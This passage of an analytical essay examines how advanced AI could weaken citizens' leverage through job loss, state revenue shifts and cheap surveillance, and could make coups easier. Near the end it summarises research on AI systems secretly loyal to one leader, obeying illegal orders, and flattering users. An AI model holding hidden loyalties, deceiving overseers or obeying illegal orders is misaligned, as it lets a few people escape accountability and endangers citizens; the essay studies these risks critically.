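People may also make themselves easier to replace. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system. Its first version did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and the next one beat 85% of entrants. A teenager who reads this has less reason to learn programming. If enough teenagers give up, the same software might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved.

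Once people's work matters less, their deliberate efforts to steer institutions become less effective. Workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if it doesn't need them, and a boycott by people with little money is not much of a threat. Elections could continue, but ministers might depend on AI systems to write laws, carry them out and explain what they mean, and voters would struggle to judge the results. A government that no longer relied on its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights.

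Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could rescue the others. A parliament might try to protect jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by automating them would have more money to lobby against such protections.

### Taxes and courts

A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate children and keep adults healthy, whether or not its ministers care about them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect this reason to disappear once most revenue comes from AI companies, much as it can in a state funded by oil. They suggest watching where governments get their money. They report that corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

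They use the same reasoning against the idea that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Most parents would probably still prefer a human teacher. But if the pupils will never earn a taxable wage, the government has less reason to pay for the school.

Carvalho thinks governments might struggle to collect the money. An AI company can register its software in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere so much to use it that they report hardly any profit. He also imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the factory sells cars, the family spends the proceeds on food and staff, and the government taxes each transaction. If the family used the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and farmed for it, there would be no transactions to tax. Governments might then have to bargain with AI companies for revenue, and the companies would gain a say in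 how to spend it. Citizens could therefore end up with a government that is rich without needing them, or one too poor to help them.

The legal system also depends on people, who write the laws, argue about them in court and enforce them. At each stage they can use discretion, as when an official overlooks a late form. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft more laws and perhaps to decide cases. This might speed up the courts, but it could also make the law too complicated for people to understand without AI. Habeas corpus would protect a prisoner much less if neither she nor the judge could follow the government's reason for holding her.

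### Losing influence and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off, and perhaps get richer, while AI systems make more of the decisions and use more of what the economy produces. Public services might improve and crime might fall. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but little influence over the countries they live in.

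Disempowerment is absolute if people cannot meet their basic needs. This could happen even in a booming economy, because AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A family could be unable to afford heating even if entertainment were free.

Relative disempowerment could increase people's effective freedom without increasing interference. But it would expose them to far more domination, because they would depend on whoever controlled the AI systems and have little to bargain with. A sceptic who wants only to be comfortable and left alone might accept this. Absolute disempowerment would be bad on any measure. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways it could happen but do not show how likely it is.

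### Elites that can do without everyone else

Carvalho describes the danger as the end of mutual dependence between classes. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, and he protected the peasants in return for the food they grew. Industrialists later needed healthy, literate workers, which gave them a reason to accept public schools and health care. Owners of capable AI and robots would need neither peasants nor workers, so Carvalho thinks they would have no material reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He calls this a tail risk, meaning he thinks it is unlikely but would be disastrous.

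One reply is that firms need customers, so they could not let everyone become poor. Drago and Laine answer that firms need only some customers. Governments want weapons, rich people may want to colonise Mars, and companies can sell land, electricity and computing power to one another. They are right that these other buyers exist, but a supermarket chain cannot easily switch to selling rockets. Firms that sell to the public would have a strong interest in making sure people still had money to spend, and at first they would have plenty of money to lobby for this.

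Some oil states are also counterexamples. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, under a sultan who did not need his people's taxes. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They say Oman's ruler was generous because he feared revolt, and that AI might help future rulers spot a revolt early. Their point about Norway leaves some hope that countries whose institutions already work well when the AI money arrives could keep them.

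### A ruler's calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler is deciding whether to grant a concession, such as free health care, that would cost him 20. He will grant it only if refusing would cost him more. The economy produces 100, and 60% of that needs people's willing cooperation. If he refuses, people cooperate less and this part of output falls by 30%, so he loses 18. There is also a 5% chance of a revolt that would cost him 200, an expected loss of 10. Refusing would cost him 28, so he grants the concession.

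AI then takes over most of the work. Only 10% of output still needs willing cooperation, and automated police help cut the chance of a revolt to 1%. If the ruler refuses, he now loses 3 in output and an expected 2 from revolt. He refuses, although he is no crueller than before.

But AI might also make the economy much larger. If output rises to 1,000 and the concession still costs 20, a 30% fall in people's 10% share would cost him 30, which is enough to change his mind.

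| Output | Share needing cooperation | Chance of revolt | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 18 + 10 = 28 | 20 | Concede |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 30 + 2 = 32 | 20 | Concede |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 30 + 2 = 32 | 200 | Refuse |

With an output of 1,000, the ruler concedes as long as people's share is above 6%, but that threshold drops to 0.6% when output is 10,000. The argument therefore holds only if people's share falls very close to zero or the cost of concessions rises as the economy grows.

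Some concessions would become a greater sacrifice for a ruler, but not all. Health care at today's standard might get cheaper. Leaving people the land and electricity that data centres could use would cost more as those became more valuable. A ruler could lose the most by letting people vote him out, since he would lose control of a much richer country. A ruler who made this calculation might build hospitals and abolish elections, leaving people comfortable but without power.

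The example also assumes that people who stop cooperating affect only their own part of output. If the last human jobs included repairing power stations, a few thousand people could stop nearly everything. If total output were 100 and fell by 30%, the ruler would lose 30 and would concede again. However, these workers might use their leverage to get better terms only for themselves.

### Would leaders lose control too?

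Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that everyone could lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the data centres and robots. All the income would therefore go to human owners unless AI systems could earn and keep money. Even if AI systems earned a lot, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that money to people.

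Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of the biggest AI companies would lose control unless AI was misaligned. There would be only a few dozen of them, with AI advisers to warn them and good reason to make a deal with one another. He guesses that everyone losing power to AI that does what its owners want is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

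He tries to make the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down what they are losing. Companies selling more truthful systems would struggle to compete, so even powerful people might get bad advice.

Davidson's objection does little to help the sceptic, because Davidson agrees that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. A president keeping his power does not make a retired nurse any freer. If Davidson is right, she needs to worry less about AI systems ruling everyone and more about who those few people are and whether anyone can remove them.

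He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from better AI. But ordinary people's leverage would be shrinking meanwhile. The citizens in the example could have won their concession when the ruler stood to lose 28 by refusing, but not once that loss had dropped to 5. They would have to demand lasting guarantees early, before there was much evidence that they needed them.

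### Votes, shares and payments

People can have a claim on what an economy produces without working. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Britain normally raises its state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. Pensioners cannot go on strike, but they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Still, working people have their own reasons to support pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old. No country has yet had nearly all its voters in the pensioners' position, so what would happen then is unknown.

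Shares provide an income too, but the richest tenth of Americans own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold, and most people in the world own none. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of Drago and Laine's series, warns that AI which replaces labour would entrench people who already have power and leave those who own nothing unable to work their way up.

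Owning assets may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong position at the start. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

Governments could pay everyone an income, which need not be a heavy burden in a much richer economy. In the illustration, a payment of 20 from an output of 1,000 is only 2%. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government, instead of the government depending on them. Anyone who criticized the government could risk losing their whole income.

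Drago and Laine add that a country which taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that did not. In their chapter on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse*, they accept that abundance might keep people materially well off anyway, but they would not trust any arrangement that left people without power.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut. The dividend is so popular that politicians have never dared to abolish it, but it has survived in a state where voters also work and pay taxes.

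### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He says the feedback in their account only makes things worse, whereas real people who see a threat organise against it. He adds that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union, for example, might absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger traditions of protecting workers.

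His historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made this a capital offence, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Swing Riots may have had an indirect effect. They were part of the violence that Aidt and Franck linked to the result of the 1831 election, and so to parliamentary reform, though the reform did not give the rioting labourers the vote.

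In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. The strike shows that workers can resist automation while they are still hard to replace, which is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

In effect, Jedlička objects that automation could make revolt more likely. In the illustration, with output at 100 and people's share at 10%, the ruler would concede if the chance of a revolt were above 8.5%. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to keep that chance low. Jedlička may be right about the early years, when many people could lose their jobs before governments had such forces. But he acknowledges that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that crushed it might end up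 stronger.

### What has happened to jobs and pay so far?

Labour's share is the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Official data on FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) page show a fall of 1.6% from a year earlier, or a little under one percentage point.

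Official statisticians often revise these figures, so small changes from one quarter to the next mean little. The measure also leaves out parts of the economy, so it is not comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues give.

Their argument implies a fall like this one, but AI cannot have caused most of it, because the share has been falling for decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. At the past year's pace, the share would take about 60 years to reach zero, though better AI could speed this up.

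American employers still need many workers. In September 2026 they had 7.5 million vacancies and laid off 1.6 million people. That same month 3.4 million workers quit, which most people do only if they expect to find another job.

The signs of trouble are clearer for young people in jobs that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers in occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development, with those in less exposed ones, such as nursing. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies might explain some of the gap, although the comparison is designed to remove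 effects that hit a whole firm at once. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no sign of wider disruption in the American labour market.

In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages can rise because each task that still needs a person becomes more valuable. Workers could therefore be doing unusually well shortly before employers stop needing them, so healthy wages would not prove Kulveit and colleagues wrong.

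Pay is also a poor measure of workers' leverage. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income, but airports close when they stop work. Data on which essential services could keep running through a general strike would help show how much leverage people still have, but no statistical agency seems to publish it.

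## How much of today's freedom depends on the cost of watching people?

Governments need people to watch other people, and they have never had enough watchers. The police cannot follow every suspect, read every message or stop every speeding car, so people get away with a great deal that the law forbids. Much of their freedom in practice depends on this. If AI did the watching, they could lose that freedom without any change in the law.

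### Rules that nobody enforces

Suppose the fine for speeding is £100 and the police catch one speeding trip in a thousand. Each speeding trip then costs the driver an average of 10p. If cameras caught every such trip, the average cost would rise to £100, even though the speed limit and the fine hadn't changed. Legislators may set a penalty high because they expect few offenders to pay it, so complete enforcement of today's rules could be much harsher than they intended.

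Patchy enforcement has also protected people from bad laws. Until 2003 Texas treated sex between two men as a crime, but the police hardly ever looked for it, and most gay couples lived together undisturbed. Officers came to John Lawrence's flat in 1998 only because an acquaintance had falsely reported a man with a gun there. They arrested Lawrence, and his case led the Supreme Court to strike down the law. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that perfect enforcement would stop bad laws from changing, because voters could hardly have decided to legalise cannabis if nobody had ever tried it.

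This kind of freedom is fragile. On Pettit's account, the Texas police dominated gay couples even while ignoring them, because any officer who took a dislike to a couple could start enforcing the law against them. Where nearly everyone breaks some rule, officials can also choose whom to punish.

Even before AI, governments could watch almost anyone they liked, but they could not watch everyone at once. Most people were safe because they were not worth the expense of watching.

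### From informers to cameras

East Germany's Stasi came about as close as anyone has to watching a whole population by hand. It had 91,015 full-time staff in October 1989, according to Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, and about 189,000 informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. In a country of about 16.4 million people, that was one full-time employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87.

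Even this was not enough to follow everybody. Gieseke shows that in the 1980s about 22% of the staff were guards and nearly 7% did typing and similar work. Only 15% were political case officers, which would be one for every 1,200 people. The Stasi also ran short of money. Its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze on staff numbers in 1983, partly because its planned funds had been cut. The total still kept growing until 1987.

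With the same ratio of full-time staff to population, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $131,000 a year. At that rate, the force would cost nearly $250 billion a year, excluding payments to informers.

Bankston and Soltani compared several ways of finding out where one person goes for 28 days:

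| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Two agents following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The five agents cost $50 an hour each and their cars $5 an hour each. A beeper saves money, but two agents still have to follow it by car. Fitting and removing the GPS device takes only four hours of agents' time, which costs $200, and the service fee is $40. The device is 770 times cheaper than the five cars because it eliminates nearly all the labour. These figures exclude equipment and the time someone spends studying the results.

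The essay grew out of *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani propose that when a new technique makes tracking at least ten times cheaper, courts should treat it as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their rule would replace a practical protection with a legal one, which is probably the best available substitute. But a later court could overturn the rule, whereas it could not have lowered the cost of using five agents.

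The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), estimates the cost of having AI look through every security camera in the United States. One picture every ten seconds adds up to about 3.15 million pictures a year per camera. Each picture takes about 1,000 tokens, the units by which AI companies charge, and a decent model costs about 10 cents per million tokens. That comes to $315 a year per camera, or $31.5 billion a year for 100 million cameras.

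This is an eighth of the cost of the imaginary American Stasi. It works out to under 4 cents an hour per camera, about the same as the cheapest phone tracking in the table. Dwarkesh Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would bring the total to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

### What the $31.5 billion leaves out

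The government does not have the footage, because most American cameras belong to shops, landlords and householders, many of whom store it on site. To get it, officials would need the owners' consent, a warrant for each owner, a great many purchases or a new law. Nobody knows exactly how many cameras there are. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google that put the number at about 70 million in 2018. That figure would cut the bill to $22 billion.

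Storage is less of an obstacle. If each picture takes up 100 kilobytes, 100 million cameras would produce about 31.5 billion gigabytes of pictures a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them for a year would cost about $7.6 billion. The government could instead keep short written notes on each picture for much less.

Errors could cost far more. The cameras would produce 864 billion pictures a day. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in a million, there would be 864,000 false alarms daily. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, the government would need 18,000 people on eight-hour shifts, which it could easily afford. But if the software were wrong about one picture in 10,000, the government would need 1.8 million people, nearly as many as the American Stasi.

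A government that does not mind punishing innocent people can act on automated flags without checking them. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as potential threats. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), officials have reportedly sometimes acted on its results when these were only uncertain probabilities.

Punishing the people whom surveillance flags also takes staff, but how many depends on the penalty. Arrests and trials need officers and judges, while a computer can issue a fine or freeze a bank account with hardly any human involvement. Chinese courts already stop people who ignore court-ordered debts from buying plane tickets. Governments could therefore impose millions of small punishments long before they could make millions of arrests.

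The true cost of watching everyone could easily be ten times the estimate. If AI prices fall tenfold a year, the software for mass surveillance would then become affordable only about a year later. But cheaper software would not make footage easier to obtain or lower police salaries.

### What surveillance has done in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how AI surveillance affects politics. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms. One contract in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's entire population.

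Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places with the most trouble buy the most of it, so a simple comparison could make it look useless. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather. They found that weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests the effect did not come simply from these places being richer or more modern.

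Police agencies that bought more of the technology went on to hire fewer staff, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. A government with fewer officers on the street has fewer people who might refuse an order, as some militiamen did in Leipzig in 1989.

The companies benefited too. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, much of it for ordinary customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Political control may therefore help pay for better AI, which makes control easier.

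The study measures unrest through news reports, and it cannot show whether people stayed at home out of contentment or fear. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against covid lockdowns despite the cameras. The police later traced some of the protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

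In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu examines what people lose when their government knows more about them. He starts from the idea that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everyone reasonably happy. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a town of 100,000 would organise a revolt if conditions got bad enough. The local government does not know who they are, so it spends 10 million yuan on a clinic, which keeps the whole town calm. If a surveillance system could then identify the 100 organisers, and the system and the arrests together cost 5 million yuan, the government would save money by arresting them and dropping the clinic.

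Xu compared how Chinese counties changed after they got digital surveillance systems with how other counties changed over the same period. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed in similar ways, which nobody can fully check. If he is right, surveillance also harms people who have no interest in politics, because the government no longer needs to win their support with public goods.

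### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American police can now trace many drivers without following them. Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates, and police forces can search one another's records. Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 of these cameras, which recorded one resident's car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. He sued the city, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled against him, reasoning that the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of his movements.

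In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched for a woman who had had an abortion, using more than 83,000 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said his officers were worried about her safety, but records that came out later showed they had discussed charging her with a crime. Reporters discovered the search because Flock's camera system logs each search and the officer's reason for it. They used the same logs to show that local police had run searches on behalf of immigration officers. Several cities then cancelled their contracts with Flock.

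The roughly 14 million people who live in the United States without secure legal status depend on patchy enforcement more than almost anyone else in the country. Immigration officers now carry an app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. In August 2025 the tax authority gave them the addresses of about 47,000 people, many of whom had probably filed tax returns because it had long promised to keep their information confidential. A federal judge blocked further sharing that November. The government still needed people to make the arrests. Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion in 2025, and the agency said it had hired 12,000 more officers and agents by the following January.

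Agencies also buy data that phone apps collect about where their users go. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past locations from the phone company, and courts usually expect one for the contents of emails. Dwarkesh Patel therefore goes too far when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for anything they share with a phone carrier or an email provider. But agencies argue that they may buy similar information from data brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, and the Senate never voted on it.

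Appeal courts have disagreed about "geofence" warrants, which order a company to identify every phone that was near a crime scene. A court in New Orleans ruled in 2024 that they are always unconstitutional. A court in Virginia allowed prosecutors to use evidence from one in 2025, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review that case. Google had meanwhile restored some of the practical protection that Alito described when it began storing location histories on users' phones instead of its own servers, so that it would no longer have the data to hand over.

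### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse to let the government use their systems for surveillance. In summer 2025 the Pentagon agreed to a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that, according to the Hoover Institution, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors.

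The Pentagon argued that Anthropic did not need its own limits on mass surveillance because such surveillance was already illegal. But no American law uses that term in a way that clearly covers buying location data in bulk and analyzing it with AI. Dwarkesh Patel points out that the National Security Agency once collected practically every American phone record under a law that allowed it to seek records "relevant" to an investigation, reasoning that some of them might prove relevant later.

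The military's better argument was that it could not safely build its operations around a product that a private company might switch off during a disagreement. Dwarkesh Patel, who sides with Anthropic, says he would probably have turned down the contract for this reason in the military's place. He objects that the government tried to ruin the company when it could have bought from another one.

OpenAI soon reached its own deal with the Pentagon and added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the action against Anthropic, finding that the government had probably retaliated against it for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case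 continued.

Refusals like Anthropic's may only delay AI surveillance. Dwarkesh Patel expects that by 2028 freely available models will be good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and no company can withdraw those models. He values the refusal mostly as a precedent that might strengthen the public expectation that governments do not use AI to watch people.

### The case for more watching

Criminals interfere with people too, and American police fail to solve about four murders in ten. A woman who is afraid to walk home may gain more freedom from a camera than she loses. Simmons (2013) quotes a federal appeals court's view that the trade-off between security and privacy often "favors security". In the same ruling, Judge Richard Posner warned that new technology makes wholesale surveillance affordable.

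*Watching Every Move*, by the writer imfk, describes a crew of burglars who travelled from Florida to rob houses in Wisconsin. Investigators identified their car from Flock's cameras. When the burglars came back in a different car, the police caught them by combining phone records with the camera images, and no single town's cameras would have been enough. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues, pooled 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13% where cameras were installed, compared with places without them. It found no significant effect on violent crime, though most of the cameras did not use AI.

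This argument must have a limit. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether people would accept cameras in their homes, given how much domestic abuse the cameras might prevent. The cameras probably would prevent some abuse, but most people would still refuse them.

Automatic enforcement can also limit officials. A speed camera records speeding regardless of the driver's race or whether he is related to the mayor, and it gives police no excuse to search his car. If everyone who broke the law were caught, legislators and their friends would also pay the fines, and they might soon repeal the sillier rules.

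People can watch the powerful as well. In January 2026 bystanders in Minneapolis filmed federal immigration officers shooting dead a nurse named Alex Pretti, and their videos contradicted the government's first account. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie in 2016 to read the expense claims of members of Congress and publicly query suspicious ones. Few citizens have time to go through thousands of restaurant bills, so AI could do this job much better than people.

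Dwarkesh Patel doubts that citizens' ability to watch the government will balance the government's ability to watch them. He thinks AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and the government starts with the police and the army. He is probably right where officials can keep their own records secret and ignore what others find. Rosie could flag a politician's suspicious lunch claim, but someone else had to make the politician repay it.

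### Who can search, and for what

The same equipment can protect people or expose them, depending on the rules for using it. New Hampshire makes the police delete a number-plate reading within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for. They can still find a stolen car, but they cannot trace where a critic of the governor has driven over the past month. The rule costs almost nothing, but the police lose some useful evidence, including travel histories that could help catch a gang of burglars.

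Such rules work only if someone outside the police can enforce them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not create authoritarian practices but makes them cheaper, extends their reach and obscures who is accountable. In the United States, reporters could get Flock's search logs, residents could sue and city councils could cancel contracts. None of this was possible in Xinjiang. Cheap surveillance will probably bring both safer streets and occasional abuses where courts and newspapers still work, but it will mostly help the government where they do not.

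Whoever is in power also decides what happens to the people surveillance identifies. After a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI had thousands of hours of video and could use facial recognition to find suspects (Oliver and Kugler, 2022). Investigators found one man through number-plate records. Prosecutors convicted more than a thousand people. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned nearly all of them, and his administration later used similar tools to look for immigrants.

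People who trust their present government therefore have to consider who might take over its records. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually good population register that recorded each person's religion. The German occupiers used it to help find Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country. In March 1943, the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived.

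## Would AI make power easier to seize and harder to take back?

People have more reason to fear a bad ruler if he is likely to stay in power for a long time. Dictators who lose power against their will usually lose it to people who work for them, and advanced AI could let a ruler govern with far fewer of those people.

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

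| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are people from the leader's inner circle, government or security forces. The count leaves out leaders who died of natural causes, lost an election or handed power to an heir.

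An insider who removes a dictator often becomes the next one. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali overthrew Tunisia's president in 1987 and ruled until an uprising drove him out in 2011. A leader's fall therefore doesn't reliably show that the regime has fallen. In *Autocratic Breakdown*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled separate data on regimes, including whether a democracy or another autocracy came next.

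### Why helpers matter more than crowds

Svolik's example of a popular uprising is the one that overthrew Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in December 1989, but the crowds won only once the army stopped using force against them. Helpers therefore matter in more than the 68% of cases.

They are also better placed to act than the public. A general already has troops and needs to win over only a few colleagues, while a protester has to hope that thousands of strangers will turn up. Svolik argues that only the threat of rebellion by allies effectively stops a dictator from taking their share of power, since no court can enforce a bargain between them. The threat does not always work, because rebels who fail can expect to die. Allies may therefore let one small grab for power pass, and then another, until the ruler is too strong to challenge. Rulers who get this far usually fall for reasons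 other than a rebellion by allies. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

The economist Bryan Caplan writes in his lecture notes that very few dictatorships have had a single person whose decision was all that mattered. In most, other people had a say in practice, and the dictator ignored them at his own risk.

A dictator's allies mostly protect themselves, and a general who can veto the dictator's plans may not object to the secret police. But ordinary people sometimes benefit when those who carry out a leader's orders hesitate. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag legislators out of the building. They did not carry out those orders, and about two and a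 half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president needs 20 officers to go along with a coup and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replaced 15 of the officers, the chance would rise to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, even though the other five were no more willing. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and some coups can survive a few refusals. Still, a leader could gain a lot by automating only part of an army.

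### Taking power with fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The researchers think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. They assume AI that is better than top human experts in areas like strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and identify three ways it could make a coup easier.

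AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. Soldiers and civil servants have their own consciences and careers, so a leader has to keep earning their cooperation. Forethought does not expect AI systems to have this loyalty by default, because there would be pressure to make them obey the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. In one of the scenarios, engineers train these systems to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and this might not matter until he gives an illegal order.

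AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Generals and opposition politicians could object to an army that openly answered to one man, but if the loyalty were secret, a legislature could approve the system and officers could come to rely on it without knowing whom it served. Forethought judged in 2025 that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover. Building it into a leading company's AI would also take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. The danger would grow if AI systems did that work, since few people might be left to notice. Better detection methods could reduce the danger, but it is hard to say whether they will improve faster than the methods of hiding loyalties.

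The third possibility is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties had equally good systems, those systems could warn them of a plot and help them resist it. But AI companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and they might never release the ones best suited to hacking or designing weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would matter as much as a five-year lead does now.

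All of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two routes also depend on governments or armies using it widely. Armed forces have good reason to be cautious about weapons that need no human operator, but they may be less careful if they think an enemy is getting ahead. And a leader would need fewer accomplices for some time before he could do without them entirely.

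Someone who took power with human help could later replace the helpers with AI. A general asked to automate the army should see that agreeing would make him dispensable, which is probably his best reason to refuse. But he may still agree because each step looks small and it is dangerous to be the only one who objects, which is also why Stalin's colleagues did not stop Stalin.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

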